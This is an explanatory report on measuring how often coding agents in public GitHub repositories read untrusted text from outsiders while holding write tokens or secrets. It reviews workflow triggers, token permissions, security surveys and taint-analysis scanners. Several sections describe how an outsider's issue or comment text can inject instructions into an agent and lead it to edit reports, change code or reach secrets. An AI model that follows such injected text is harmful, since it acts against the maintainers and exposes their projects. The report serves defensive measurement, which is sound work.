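# Measuring how often coding agents in public repositories are exposed to untrusted input

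## How a coding agent comes to read text written by strangers

GitHub is a website that hosts software projects, each in a repository that stores the project's files and the history of every change. Anyone with an account can contribute to a public repository by opening an issue (a post that reports a bug or asks for a feature), commenting, or proposing a change to the code (a pull request). The maintainers, who have write access, decide what to do with these contributions. Many projects now leave part of this work to a coding agent, a language model that can use tools, such as a shell or the GitHub interface, to act on a software project. When a contribution arrives, the agent starts automatically and reads it.

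That contribution may come from an outsider, meaning a GitHub user with no write access to the project. Researchers have tried to count the public repositories in which an outsider's text reaches an agent with some power over the project. Their counts depend on a few settings in GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service.

### Workflows, tokens and secrets

Programmers mostly use GitHub Actions to build and test software, but it can respond to almost any event in a repository. One example in GitHub's introduction is adding a label, such as "bug" or "documentation", to each new issue.

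To automate the chore, a maintainer writes a workflow, a file that tells GitHub Actions what to run and when. The file sits in the repository's `.github/workflows` folder, which anyone can read if the project is public. It names a trigger, the event that starts the workflow (here, someone opening an issue), and lists one or more jobs, each made up of steps that run in order. A step either runs a script or calls an action, a reusable component that often comes from another developer. When somebody opens an issue, GitHub assigns the job to a runner, usually a fresh virtual machine, which carries out the steps. A simple labeller might attach the label "bug" to any issue with the word "crash" in its title. A properly written script of this kind can do nothing else with the title, whatever it contains.

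Attaching a label changes the repository, so the job needs a credential. Before each job, GitHub issues a temporary one called the `GITHUB_TOKEN`. It works only for the repository that contains the workflow and expires when the job finishes, or after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines. Token permissions determine what this credential can read or change, and GitHub sets them separately for areas such as code, issues, pull requests and packages. Every repository has default token permissions. In the July 2025 version of GitHub's reference table, *Permissions for the GITHUB_TOKEN*, the permissive default gives read and write access to nearly every area, including code. The restricted default gives read access only, and only to code, packages and basic metadata.

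According to GitHub, a workflow file can override the default token permissions, first for the whole workflow and then for a single job. Once a file lists any permissions, GitHub withholds those it leaves out. The labeller needs only to read the code and write to issues, and one of GitHub's sample jobs requests exactly those two permissions. If the file lists no permissions, the token gets a default set that the file does not show, so a survey of workflow files alone cannot determine what the token can do. GitHub also warns that an action can use the token even when the workflow doesn't explicitly pass it on. An agent's access therefore depends on the permissions of its whole job, and the lines that call the agent may not mention the token.

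The other kind of credential is a secret, a password or key that maintainers store with GitHub for an organisation, a repository or a deployment environment to avoid writing it in a public file. A secret can give access to services outside the repository. One may allow a job to publish a package, and another may allow it to make paid calls to a language model. Many secrets stay valid long after the job has ended.

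### What an outsider can start

An outsider cannot push code to a project but can open an issue, write a comment, or copy the repository (the copy is called a fork) and open a pull request from the copy. All of these events can start a workflow, but GitHub gives some of the resulting runs more access than others.

| Trigger | What the outsider does | Source of the workflow file | Token | Secrets |
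|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pull_request`, from a fork | Opens or updates a pull request | The pull request, merged with the project's code | Read-only | Withheld |
| `pull_request_target` | Opens or updates a pull request | The project's default branch | As the project sets it, write access included | Available |
| `issues` | Opens an issue | The project's default branch | As the project sets it, write access included | Available |
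| `issue_comment` | Writes, edits or deletes a comment | The project's default branch | As the project sets it, write access included | Available |

The precautions in the first row exist because the outsider may have rewritten the workflow file itself. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that these runs get a read-only token and no other secrets, and that some must wait for approval. An agent whose model key is a stored secret cannot reach its model from such a run, so a maintainer who wants an agent to review outsiders' pull requests has a reason to pick a different trigger.

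That trigger is often `pull_request_target`. It responds to the same event but takes the workflow from the default branch, the project's main line of code, which outsiders cannot change. GitHub therefore considers it safe to grant secrets and write access, as long as the workflow does not fetch the fork's code and run it. Some workflows do fetch and run that code. *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (Fiedler and Larson, 2026) lists several incidents that began with this trigger, including malicious releases on the Python Package Index in December 2024.

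GitHub has tightened the trigger three times since. Outsiders could once aim a pull request at an old branch that still had a flawed version of the workflow. GitHub closed that route from December 8, 2025 (*Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025). In June 2026 GitHub (2026) released a version of its checkout action, the component that copies code onto the runner, that blocks a fork's code in the most common dangerous patterns. GitHub was due to extend this protection to older supported versions a month later. In the third and largest change, GitHub would block the trigger in all public repositories from December 2, 2026, unless a policy explicitly allows it (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). A survey that collected its files before that date reflects looser defaults, and some of the workflows in it may remain unchanged in their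 repositories even though GitHub refuses to run them.

None of these protections applies to the labeller. The default block covers only `pull_request_target`, and GitHub states that the checkout change does not cover `issue_comment`. GitHub's *Compromised runners* lists issue and comment events among those that lack the restrictions on forks, so an attacker who gained control of such a run could try to steal secrets or use the token's write access. Any outsider can start the labeller's run, which has whatever access the maintainers gave it.

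### What changes when an agent does the labelling

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an issue labeller, simplified from a real project, in which a coding agent rather than a script chooses the labels. When somebody opens an issue, the first job calls an action that runs the agent. The workflow file contains the prompt, which has a sentence from the maintainers asking for suitable labels, then placeholders for the issue's title and body, then a request to answer in a fixed format. GitHub fills in the placeholders with whatever the issue's author wrote. The agent reads the completed prompt and returns its choice, and a script in a second job attaches the labels.

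The outsider's text enters at the placeholders. In other workflows its route is less visible, because agents also read comments, proposed code changes, logs and files, and can fetch some of these themselves while they work.

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. It is possible because a language model receives the maintainers' request and the outsider's text as one sequence of words. A conventional program can keep an issue title in a variable and treat it only as data. If programmers fail to do this, an attacker still has to write something that a shell or other interpreter accepts as a command. Text aimed at an agent does not have to follow any such syntax. The agent works out what to do from the meaning of the whole input, so it may follow a sentence in the issue that reads like a request. Wang and colleagues describe this as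 the difference between semantic influence and control of syntax.

Maintainers can state in the prompt that everything inside the issue is data, never an instruction. Microsoft's threat researchers studied agents in GitHub workflows in 2026, and the company recommends this warning as only one layer of defence, which makes the agent more predictable and stops simple attempts to inject instructions. The warning is text in the same input as the issue, so its effect depends on how the model responds to all of that text together.

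The effect of a successful injection depends on what the agent can do. If the labeller were a plain language-model call, which only returns text, the likely damage would be a wrong label, and only because a later script acts on the answer. (Wang and colleagues treat this route through a script as a separate pattern from direct influence over the agent's tools.) If the labeller also had a shell and a token that can write to issues, the same prompt could lead it to edit or close other people's reports. Under the permissive default, it might also be able to change the project's code.

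A guard is a check that stops outsiders from starting the agent. In Wang and colleagues' example, the action's guard is an input named `allow-users`, which lists the GitHub users who may run it. The example workflow sets this input to an asterisk, which admits everybody. If it listed only the maintainers, an outsider's issue would not start the agent. Guards can also sit outside the workflow file. In June 2026 GitHub (2026) previewed rules that let administrators choose who may trigger workflows and through which events, across a whole organisation if they wish. By August, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*, GitHub was also holding suspicious-looking runs until an owner approved them.

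The guard has a drawback for an agent that labels issues, because outsiders open many of the issues that need labels. Maintainers who want the agent to handle those issues can instead give it read-only access and leave the labelling to a separate job that accepts only labels from a fixed list. GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's own product, takes a similar approach. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, reports that since October 28, 2026 any repository on the site can use it to run agents for tasks such as sorting issues, and that it converts plain-English descriptions into ordinary workflow files. Agents get read-only access by default, and separate jobs do the writing. But InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these protections do not cover write permissions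 that a maintainer grants directly, or custom jobs. The product's name can be confusing, because the research literature uses "agentic workflow" for any workflow that runs a coding agent, whatever tool produced it.

### When a workflow is exposed

An agentic workflow is exposed when three conditions hold together:

1. An outsider can start it.
2. Its agent reads untrusted input, that is, text that an outsider can write.
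3. Its agent holds write access or a secret.

The labeller with the asterisk meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on its token and on whether a study counts the secret key that an agent usually needs to call its model. Microsoft found a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code action that let an agent reach its own model key, and Anthropic fixed the flaw in May 2026. Two careful researchers could report quite different totals from the same files, depending on whether they count this key. If they do, nearly every agent that outsiders can start and address will qualify as exposed. If they count only write access and other secrets, a read-only labeller will not.

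Microsoft advises maintainers to use a different test, the "Agents Rule of Two", which Meta published in October 2025. As Microsoft applies it to GitHub, a workflow should never combine untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or secrets, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that holds a secret but can't send it anywhere or change anything satisfies the Rule of Two, yet it can meet all three conditions for exposure given above. Conversely, if only maintainers can start an agent and one of them asks it to look into an outsider's issue, the outsider's text still reaches the agent. Such a workflow may break the Rule of Two, but it is not exposed as defined here, because the outsider had to wait for a maintainer to act, so a count of exposed workflows leaves out that risk.

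### Five different things to count

The easiest measurement is to count agents by searching workflow files for the names of known agent actions. The total includes both agents that label issues from strangers and agents that run weekly on the maintainers' own code and read no outside text. It shows how widely agents are used, but not how often they are exposed to untrusted input, because the search does not check who can start an agent or what it can access.

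Counting exposed workflows is harder because it requires checking the three conditions for each file, and some of the answers depend on repository defaults, organisation policies or an action's built-in guards. Even if a workflow is correctly counted as exposed, an attack on it may fail because the agent has no tool that could do damage, a sandbox confines it, or the model never follows the outsider's instruction.

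To confirm a flaw, researchers need evidence that an outsider's text can cause something the maintainers did not intend. For the labeller, a researcher might show this on a private copy of the workflow. Studies differ in what they accept as confirmation, and an expert's reading of the file is weaker evidence than a working test or a maintainer's agreement. The number of confirmed flaws also depends on how many cases the researchers had time to examine, so a low number may reflect how few they examined.

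Attempted attacks leave traces in issues and comments, but counting them measures how often people try to attack, which may not track exposure. Someone can hide instructions for an agent in a project that doesn't use one, and an exposed labelling agent may go years without an attempt. Microsoft saw one attempt in a fork of a documentation project, and believes the actor was using the fork for testing. The attempt was real, but it is little evidence of the danger to the original project.

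Harm means an actual result, such as a stolen key, altered code or a malicious release. Most attempts may cause no harm, and a theft that nobody notices goes unrecorded. Harm can also come through a workflow without any agent, as in some of the incidents Fiedler and Larson list, so an investigator has to establish that an agent played a part before counting a case. The units also differ. Presence and exposure are counts of files or repositories at one moment, attempts are counts of posts over a period, and a single harmful release can reach thousands of users who have never opened its repository.

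## Surveys of permissions and security practices in ordinary workflows

Researchers counted risky settings in workflow files before agents were common in workflows. Their surveys don't include agents, but they cover the tokens and secrets that an agent holds once a maintainer adds it to a workflow.

Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, carried out the first large survey of GitHub workflows. Huang and Lin (2025), in *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, compared the same workflow files at two dates. Kubo, Kanei and colleagues (2026), in *Action Required*, looked for five recommended practices and asked developers why they had skipped them. Chaiwut and Nikiforakis (2025), in *Time for Actions*, crawled the GitHub Actions Marketplace, a public catalogue of reusable actions, every week for four months.

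| Survey | Sample | Date of the data | Checks on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koishybayev and colleagues | 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories | Activity from 2019 to July 2021 | Manual review of suspected leaks and of security fixes in actions |
| Huang and Lin | 18,938 workflows in 5,246 repositories | December 2022 and September 2024 | Manual review of 40 scanner reports, all correct |
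| Kubo and colleagues | 861,680 workflows in 338,812 repositories | June 2025 | Manual review of 100 repositories, all classified as expected |
| Chaiwut and Nikiforakis | 23,757 actions | December 2024 to April 2025 | Repeated crawls, with an average false positive rate of 0.71% |

### What the 99.8% figure counts

Koishybayev and colleagues began with four security properties that they think any automation service of this kind should have:

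- **Admittance control:** only authorised people can add, change or delete workflows.
- **Execution control:** only authorised people decide which events start a workflow.
- **Code control:** they also decide what code runs, and it behaves the same way each time.
- **Access to secrets:** a secret reaches only the steps to which the workflow passes it.

The researchers split the four properties into ten conditions and compared GitHub with Travis CI, CircleCI, Jenkins and GitLab. None of the properties always held on GitHub. Several of the failures occurred because the default token could write to the repository's code. The researchers then examined workflow files in bulk and counted how many had settings that left them open to these weaknesses.

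According to their abstract, 99.8% of workflows "are overprivileged and have read-write access" to the repository. The researchers got this figure by counting the workflow files with a `permissions` field, which sets what the token may do. Only 900 of the roughly 447,000 files (0.2%) had one, and the researchers assumed that the rest ran with the default at the time, which was read and write access.

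They were right about the default, but the field was new. GitHub (2021) introduced it on April 20, 2021, and the activity records behind the sample end that July, so most developers had had about three months to learn of the field and add it to files that already worked. The same announcement gave administrators a setting that restricts the default token for a repository or an organisation. This setting does not appear in the workflow file, so some of the 99.8% may have had read-only tokens. GitHub also gave a read-only token to every run that began with a pull request from a fork. Almost a third of the workflows had the `pull_request` trigger, so the same file could have write access in some runs and not in others.

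How the repositories were chosen also affects what the figure means. Koishybayev and colleagues found them through GH Archive, a public record of events on GitHub. GH Archive doesn't log workflow runs, so they searched for events from the bot account that workflows use when they act on GitHub. This produced 326,410 repository names, from which they kept the repositories that were not forks and contained a workflow. Every project in the sample had therefore at some point run a workflow that did something visible on GitHub, such as pushing code or posting a comment. Koishybayev and colleagues acknowledge that in these cases a change to the repository is "an expected side-effect". Such a workflow usually needs write access, so read-only access is a poor standard for judging this sample.

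Of the 900 files that had the field, 62% set it to read-only. The researchers did not examine whether the rest needed more.

### When a token has too much access

A token is over-privileged if it can do something that its job doesn't need. Researchers can only partly determine what a token can do from the workflow file, because the default permissions come from an enterprise, organisation or repository setting that the public cannot see.

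The issue labeller from the previous section needs to read code and write to issues. Its token could come out in several ways:

| Permissions in the file | Default | What the token can do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None listed | Permissive | Change nearly everything, including code | Too much access |
| None listed | Restricted | Read only | Too little: the labeller fails |
| Read code, write issues | Either | Exactly that | Correct |
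| `write-all` | Either | Change everything the token covers | Too much access |

A scanner that looks for missing declarations flags the first two rows, although the token in the second has too few permissions to do any damage. It passes the last row because `write-all`, a shorthand described in GitHub's *Assigning permissions to jobs*, counts as a declaration. A scanner that requires read-only access would flag the file whose permissions are set correctly.

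When a workflow file has no `permissions` field, its token's permissions also depend on the age of the project. On February 2, 2023, GitHub (2023) made read-only the default for new repositories in personal accounts and for new organisations outside an enterprise. Existing repositories kept their settings. A new repository inside an organisation inherits the organisation's setting, so a project from 2024 can still have the permissive default if its organisation is older.

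According to GitHub documentation from August 2021, if an organisation chooses the restricted default, its repositories cannot choose the permissive one. But anyone with write access to a repository can still add permissions by editing the workflow file.

The permissions a job needs are harder to determine from outside. In June 2023, GitHub (2023) released a tool that monitors a project's workflow runs and recommends the minimum permissions. The company said that "a significant number of workflows" still had write-all tokens by default without needing them, but gave no figure. Monitoring runs comes closer to measuring over-privilege than reading workflow files does, but a permission that a job uses only for a yearly release will look unnecessary for most of the year. None of the four surveys measured which permissions jobs needed, so their permission figures count only what developers declared.

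### Declarations have become more common

Huang and Lin provide the best evidence of change because they looked at the same files twice. They selected active projects created before 2023 with at least 100 stars and 100 commits, and more than 100 forks. They matched these with workflows that Muralee, Koishybayev and colleagues had collected in late 2022 to test a taint analysis tool (*ARGUS*, 2023), and kept only the files that existed at both dates.

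| Permissions in the file | December 2022 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 74.9% |
| Set for the whole workflow | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| Set for individual jobs | 6.3% | 9.5% |

GitHub's February 2023 change to the default token permissions cannot explain this, since it did not apply to existing repositories and would not have altered the files anyway. Maintainers must have edited them. Because existing repositories kept their old default, the 74.9% probably still had the permissive one in 2024 unless an administrator had changed it. A missing declaration is therefore stronger evidence of a broad token in this sample than it would be among newer projects.

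These figures and the earlier 99.8% don't form a single trend because they come from different kinds of repositories. Fewer than half of the repositories in the 2021 sample had a star, whereas Huang and Lin selected popular, busy projects. Huang and Lin also excluded every workflow created after 2022, so if developers declare permissions mainly in new files, the survey understates the improvement. But their rule only tests whether a declaration exists, so adding `write-all` would also count as an improvement.

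Huang and Lin also sorted workflows by how easily an attacker could start them. Of the workflows without declared permissions in 2024, 589 (about 4%), down from 693 in 2022, had a trigger that any GitHub user can set off unaided, such as opening an issue. The rest had triggers that require write access or some further condition, such as a maintainer's approval of a pull request.

Progress was weaker on other measures. Cases in which a workflow handled secrets carelessly rose from 2,345 to 2,617, and possible command injections, in which a shell runs untrusted text as a command, rose from 102 to 114, though neither change was statistically significant. The number of references to actions from unverified creators without a fixed version rose by 293, but the number of workflows containing any such references fell by 429.

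### The same practice under different rules

The measured rate of pinning, or fixing an action's version, for example, depends heavily on which references count as pinned. A workflow can refer to an action by a tag, a branch or a commit hash. The action's owner can move a tag to different code, but a full commit hash always identifies the same code. In March 2025, attackers used a stolen credential to redirect a popular action's tags to malicious code that printed secrets in workflow logs.

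In the 2021 data, about 1% of references to third-party actions used a commit hash. Kubo and colleagues found that 16.2% of repositories that use third-party actions pinned them properly in 2025. The two figures can't be compared directly because the newer one counts repositories, not references, and uses a different rule. The rule is stricter in that all of a repository's third-party actions must pass, but more lenient in that it accepts tags when GitHub has verified the action's creator. Huang and Lin's scanner uses a third rule, ignoring actions from verified creators and flagging any other third-party action that lacks a full commit hash. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) notes that workflow scanners in general vary in scope, precision and rule sets.

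Verification is a weak sign of safety. Only 4.2% of creators on the Marketplace had a verification badge in April 2025. When Chaiwut and Nikiforakis applied for one, GitHub replied that it reserves the badge for organisations in its technology partner programme, so individual developers cannot get it however careful they are.

The Marketplace survey used GWChecker, a scanner that Koishybayev and colleagues had built from their security properties. Chaiwut and Nikiforakis ran it on newly published and newly removed actions, including the workflows in their repositories. Missing commit hashes were the most common problem, with an average of 304 cases a week among new actions. On March 26, 2025, the scanner also flagged 136 new actions because their workflows ran on code pushes or pull requests. The researchers found that most of these workflows simply tested the action's own code, and judged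 the triggers reasonable.

The search for leaked secrets in the 2021 data shows how few flagged cases may turn out to be flaws. Koishybayev and colleagues found 2,240 places where a workflow seemed to contain a password or key in plain text. They filtered these down to 333 and reported them to the projects. Only 11 projects confirmed an accidental leak and fixed it, but most didn't answer, so 11 is a minimum. Some maintainers said they had published a key on purpose, because outsiders' pull requests needed it to run a test and GitHub withholds stored secrets from forks.

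### What developers say about missing practices

Kubo and colleagues began with 16 practices from GitHub's security guidance and kept five that they could check from public files and ask ordinary contributors about. Token permissions were not among the five. They dropped some practices because the relevant settings are private, and the guidance on secrets because they could see which projects used GitHub's secret storage but not which others should. Measuring over-privilege is difficult for the same reason, since a file doesn't show what the project needs.

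They also surveyed developers in July 2025. The table compares the share of applicable repositories in which they found each practice with the share of respondents who reported following it. The last column covers only respondents who did not.

| Practice | Found in repositories | Reported by developers | Non-users unaware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming reviewers for particular files (CODEOWNERS) | 7.1% | 17.6% | 41.4% |
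| Keeping event data out of scripts | 52.9% | 46.1% | 50.0% |
| Running OpenSSF Scorecard, a security rating tool | 0.6% | 5.9% | 71.6% |
| Pinning third-party actions | 16.2% | 19.4% (commit hash only) | 21.3% |
| Updating actions automatically with Dependabot | 10.7% | 43.4% | 36.2% |

The researchers wrote to 1,800 people who had each made at least 50 contributions to workflow configuration, and 102 completed the survey. These respondents are not typical developers, and since they answered a long questionnaire about workflow security, they probably care more about it than most. That would help explain the higher rates in the third column.

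Their comments are more useful than their rates because the comments explain some of the gaps in the files. Some developers updated their actions with Renovate instead of Dependabot. Others reviewed every workflow change without using a CODEOWNERS file, and one respondent, the project's only maintainer, had no use for such a file. An automated check counts all these people as failing to follow the practice. Three respondents misunderstood Dependabot and rejected it because it did not support their programming language, which makes no difference when it updates actions.

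The manual checks on these surveys do not address this problem. Kubo and colleagues examined 100 random repositories for coding errors in their detector and found none, so the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% at the 95% confidence level. The equivalent figure for Huang and Lin's 40 reports is about 7%, if they chose the reports at random. Those are good results for programs that look for specific text in a file. They support the claim that a setting is missing, but not the claim that the project is less safe without it. Huang and Lin's check also does not measure recall, because they reviewed only what the scanner had reported.

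### What matters once an agent holds the token

Excess permissions in a simple script usually go unused unless someone compromises the script or one of its actions. With an agent, text from an outsider may be enough to cause their use, so the findings about tokens and secrets are more serious for agents than for ordinary workflows.

Koishybayev and colleagues observed that workflows ran with write access by default, even when started by a comment on an issue, which is how many agents start. Huang and Lin's 589 workflows are the closest in these surveys to exposed workflows, because anyone can start them and many probably still have a broad default token. They contain no known agents, so the count is not an estimate of exposure. But if a maintainer added an agent to one of them without changing the permissions, the agent would get the default token.

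About half of the repositories in the 2021 data (49.7%) passed at least one secret to a workflow. Koishybayev and colleagues found that every step in a job could access the secrets passed to any other step. They counted 4,500 external actions that received secrets directly and 5,700 that had this indirect access. GitHub told them that the behaviour was intentional and that it planned to restrict it. Where this behaviour persists, an agent with a shell might reach a publishing key meant for a later step, and a survey that checks only the lines that call the agent would miss that key.

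Koishybayev and colleagues reported that 23.7% of workflows in the 2021 data start on a pull request and use code from the repository, which lets an outsider run their own code. Kubo and colleagues cite these workflows as vulnerable to malicious pull requests. The figure matters less here because runs from forks normally get a read-only token and no secrets, and attackers at the time mainly wanted free computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Only 1.9% of workflows used the `pull_request_target` trigger, which does give outsiders' pull requests access to secrets.

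Pinning does not stop prompt injection, because the outsider's text arrives through the issue or comment whichever version of the action is running, but it does affect how long a measurement stays valid. If a workflow refers to an agent's action by a tag, the action's developer can change its built-in guard without any change to the workflow file. A researcher who wants to know whether outsiders could start that agent on a given day therefore has to record which version the tag pointed to. Chaiwut and Nikiforakis found that eight actions accounted for more than half of all the use they counted. Agent actions may be similarly concentrated, in which case a change to one guard could affect many projects at once.

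## Tracing untrusted text into shell commands

In an ordinary workflow, an outsider can gain control of a job and its token through script injection, in which text the outsider wrote runs as a command. GitHub counts script injection among the most common vulnerabilities in the repositories it hosts.

Suppose a maintainer writes a workflow that prints the title of every new issue in its log, using a one-line script with a placeholder for the title. GitHub replaces the placeholder with the real title before passing the script to the shell, the program that runs commands. The shell receives a single script, with nothing to separate the maintainer's words from those of the outsider who opened the issue. If the title contains characters with a special meaning in the shell, part of it may run as a command, with access to any token and secrets the job has.

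The usual repair is to put the title in an environment variable, a named value stored outside the script, and have the script refer to the variable by name. The shell then treats the title as data. GitHub warns that the text is still untrusted, since a later command could use it unsafely.

According to GitHub's *Script injections*, maintainers should be wary of any event field whose name ends in a word such as `title`, `body`, `message`, `email` or `head_ref`. (`head_ref` is the name of a pull request's source branch, which the outside contributor chooses.) Attackers use these fields. Datadog's *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) describes an AI-powered campaign that exploited untrusted input in workflows. The security company StepSecurity found that the attackers ran code in more than half of the repositories they targeted.

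### Following text from step to step

A simple detector searches each script for a placeholder that names an untrusted field. GitHub's first workflow check in CodeQL, its code analysis tool, worked this way. This kind of search would find the issue-title example but miss untrusted text that reaches the script indirectly.

Muralee and colleagues found one such indirect path in a workflow that guesses the type of each new issue. The workflow copies the issue's body into an environment variable and passes it to another developer's action, which replaces one punctuation mark with another but does not make the text safe. A later script inserts the action's output through a placeholder. Because the placeholder refers only to the output of an earlier step, searching the script for untrusted fields finds nothing, even though the outsider's text ends up there.

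Untrusted text can also reach a script indirectly, through a file. GitHub describes a workflow that starts when another one finishes, downloads a file from the earlier run and puts its contents into a script. This is dangerous because an outsider's pull request can start the first workflow and determine what the file contains. Many files passed this way are harmless, so a tool has to consider the trigger as well as the script to recognise the danger.

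Taint analysis handles such cases by following data through a program without running it. The analyst first lists the sources, where untrusted text enters (such as an issue title), and the sinks, operations that are dangerous if that text reaches them (such as a shell command). The tool marks everything from a source as tainted, along with anything copied or built from it. It removes the mark when the text passes through a sanitizer, an operation that makes the text harmless. If marked text reaches a sink, the tool raises an alert.

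Actions complicate tracing because their code is usually in other repositories. A tool can analyse each action once and store a summary of what it does with its inputs. For an action that swaps punctuation marks, the summary would record that a tainted input produces a tainted output. When GitHub added taint analysis to CodeQL, its researchers examined thousands of popular actions and recorded 62 sources, 129 summaries and 2,199 sinks.

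Muralee and colleagues built ARGUS, the first taint analysis tool for GitHub workflows. ARGUS orders a workflow's jobs so that each comes after the jobs it depends on, then goes through the steps, keeping a list of tainted values. If a step runs a script, ARGUS checks whether a tainted value appears in the script and whether the script passes it on. If a step calls an action, ARGUS looks up its summary of that action.

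ARGUS recognises few sanitizers. For example, it counts text as safe when it is passed to a program as a separate item in a list, since it can't then become a new command. But it ignores if-conditions inside actions, because mistaking a weak check for a sound one would hide real flaws, and it does not evaluate conditions between steps. A workflow that checks who wrote a comment before using it can therefore still cause an alert. This had little effect on ARGUS's accuracy on ordinary workflows. But a guard in an agentic workflow may be a condition of this kind, and a tool that ignores it will count a protected agent as exposed.

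### What ARGUS found in 2.8 million workflows

Muralee and colleagues took the names of public repositories from GH Archive in November 2022 and downloaded their current workflow files in November and December. They collected 2,778,483 workflows from 1,014,819 repositories. ARGUS raised alerts on 27,465 of the workflows (1.0%), in 16,003 repositories (1.6%).

The researchers then sorted the alerts by severity and checked some of them by hand.

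| Severity | What an attacker needs and gains | Workflows with alerts | Checked | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Write access or secrets, without a maintainer's approval | 3,643 | 3,643 | 3,322 (91.2%) |
| Medium | Write access or secrets, but only after a maintainer approves a change | 7,443 | 1,000 | 985 (98.5%) |
| Low | No effect on the repository | 16,379 | 1,000 | 991 (99.1%) |
| Total | | 27,465 | 5,643 | 5,298 (93.9%) |

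The researchers checked every high-severity alert and describe the other two groups as random samples of 1,000. They also tried sample exploits on isolated copies of repositories. Many false alarms came from placeholders that could not carry an attack, such as one that only returns true or false depending on whether a comment contains a certain phrase.

The overall confirmation rate of 93.9% should not be applied to the remaining 21,822 alerts. High-severity alerts have the lowest rate, and they make up 65% of the checked cases but only 13% of all alerts. Every unchecked alert is of medium or low severity. It is better to use each class's own rate:

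3,322 + (0.985 × 7,443) + (0.991 × 16,379) ≈ 26,900

On this estimate, about 98% of the alerts are real flaws, though most have no effect on the repository.

By the same reasoning, the abstract's figure of 4,307 is a lower bound. It is the sum of the 3,322 confirmed high-severity workflows and the 985 confirmed medium-severity ones, so it leaves out 6,443 medium-severity alerts that nobody checked. If 98.5% of those are also real, the total for the two classes is about 10,650.

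Only 1,015 of the 7,443 medium-severity workflows (14%) had a flow that passed through an action, but at least 597 of the 1,000 sampled for checking did. A simple random sample would almost never differ this much, so either the sample was drawn some other way or one of the published counts is wrong. The effect on the estimate is probably small, because only 15 of the 1,000 failed the check. Even if none of those 15 had a flow through an action, correcting for the imbalance would lower the total only to about 10,500.

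ARGUS also missed some flaws, but it is hard to know how many. It could not analyse 13,445 action versions that run in Docker containers, and it did not follow text through files. The researchers checked 100 random workflows that had no alert and found no flaws. But as with Kubo and colleagues' 100 repositories, finding none in a sample of this size is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Among the 2.75 million workflows without an alert, that would be about 80,000 missed flaws, three times as many as ARGUS reported, so its recall could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly 100%.

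The severity ratings are less certain than the flaws themselves. Muralee and colleagues discovered an undocumented GitHub behaviour that gave some outsiders' pull requests the project's normal token and secrets. Without that behaviour, 399 high-severity alerts and 975 medium-severity alerts would not be in those two classes. ARGUS also reads token permissions for the whole workflow, not each job, and cannot detect when the default permissions are restricted. Some workflows may therefore have had less access than their ratings imply.

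The relevant figure for what an outsider could do alone is the 3,322 confirmed high-severity workflows, about 0.12% of the collection. Roughly a tenth of them may depend on the undocumented behaviour. The files also predate GitHub's 2023 change to the default token permissions.

Maintainers had confirmed far fewer cases when the paper appeared. Few projects had enabled GitHub's private vulnerability reporting, so the researchers opened issues in 1,730 repositories asking maintainers to enable it. They were able to report 185 vulnerable workflows, of which maintainers confirmed 95 and fixed 93.

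### Flaws inside actions

The 80 vulnerable actions are a separate finding. Each takes an outsider's text directly from the event and passes it to a dangerous function, so a workflow that uses the action inherits the flaw even if its own file contains nothing suspicious. One such action appeared in 64 workflows. The total is 80 when all versions of an action count as one, and 146 when each version is counted separately.

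Many more actions are dangerous only if a workflow gives them untrusted text. GitHub's own action for running short scripts, for example, has to run what it receives. Most workflows use such actions safely, so a scanner that flagged every use would mostly produce false alarms.

In 447 (13%) of the confirmed high-severity workflows, every flow passed through an action, so a tool that reads only workflow files could not trace them. Muralee and colleagues also ran two pattern-based tools on the same collection: GHAST, from an earlier academic study, and GitHub's old CodeQL check, to which they added ARGUS's sources and sinks. Of the 4,307 confirmed flaws, the CodeQL check found 1,527 and GHAST found 744.

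Action summaries explain only part of the difference. At least 1,800 of the 2,780 flaws that the CodeQL check missed involved flows that stayed within the workflow file, so the check must also have failed to follow text between steps. According to the abstract, ARGUS's discovery rate is more than seven times that of existing tools, which matches the ratio of its alerts to GHAST's (27,465 to 3,775). ARGUS found about six times as many confirmed flaws of high or medium severity as GHAST, and about three times as many as the CodeQL check.

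### Where the scanners disagree

ARGUS is one of many tools that read workflow files. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* compares nine others. The researchers began with 30 candidates and kept those that were open source, maintained and able to run locally. They excluded ARGUS because nobody had updated it for more than two years, and CodeQL because one of its components was not open source.

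Two of the researchers read each scanner's documentation and code and identified 83 detection rules. They sorted these into ten kinds of weakness, including injection, excessive permissions, exposed secrets and unpinned actions. Five of the nine lead maintainers replied to a request for comments, and all five agreed with how the researchers sorted their rules. The researchers then ran every scanner with its default settings on 2,722 workflows from 388 popular repositories belonging to large technology companies.

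The table shows how many of the 2,722 workflows each scanner flagged for three of the weaknesses. The other four scanners look only for unpinned actions or exposed secrets.

| Scanner | Injection | Excessive permissions | Privileged trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| scorecard | 5 (0.2%) | 1,600 (58.8%) | 11 (0.4%) |
| actionlint | 21 (0.8%) | 24 (0.9%) | No rule |
| poutine | 61 (2.2%) | 47 (1.7%) | 112 (4.1%) |
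| semgrep | 128 (4.7%) | No rule | 10 (0.4%) |
| zizmor | 432 (15.9%) | 1,046 (38.4%) | 184 (6.8%) |

Depending on the scanner, between 0.2% and 15.9% of the same files were flagged for an injection weakness. The results differ mainly because the scanners look for different things. zizmor flags any placeholder that GitHub expands inside executed code, while poutine looks for a few specific high-risk patterns. The number of workflows flagged for unpinned actions also varied by scanner, from 959 to 2,178.

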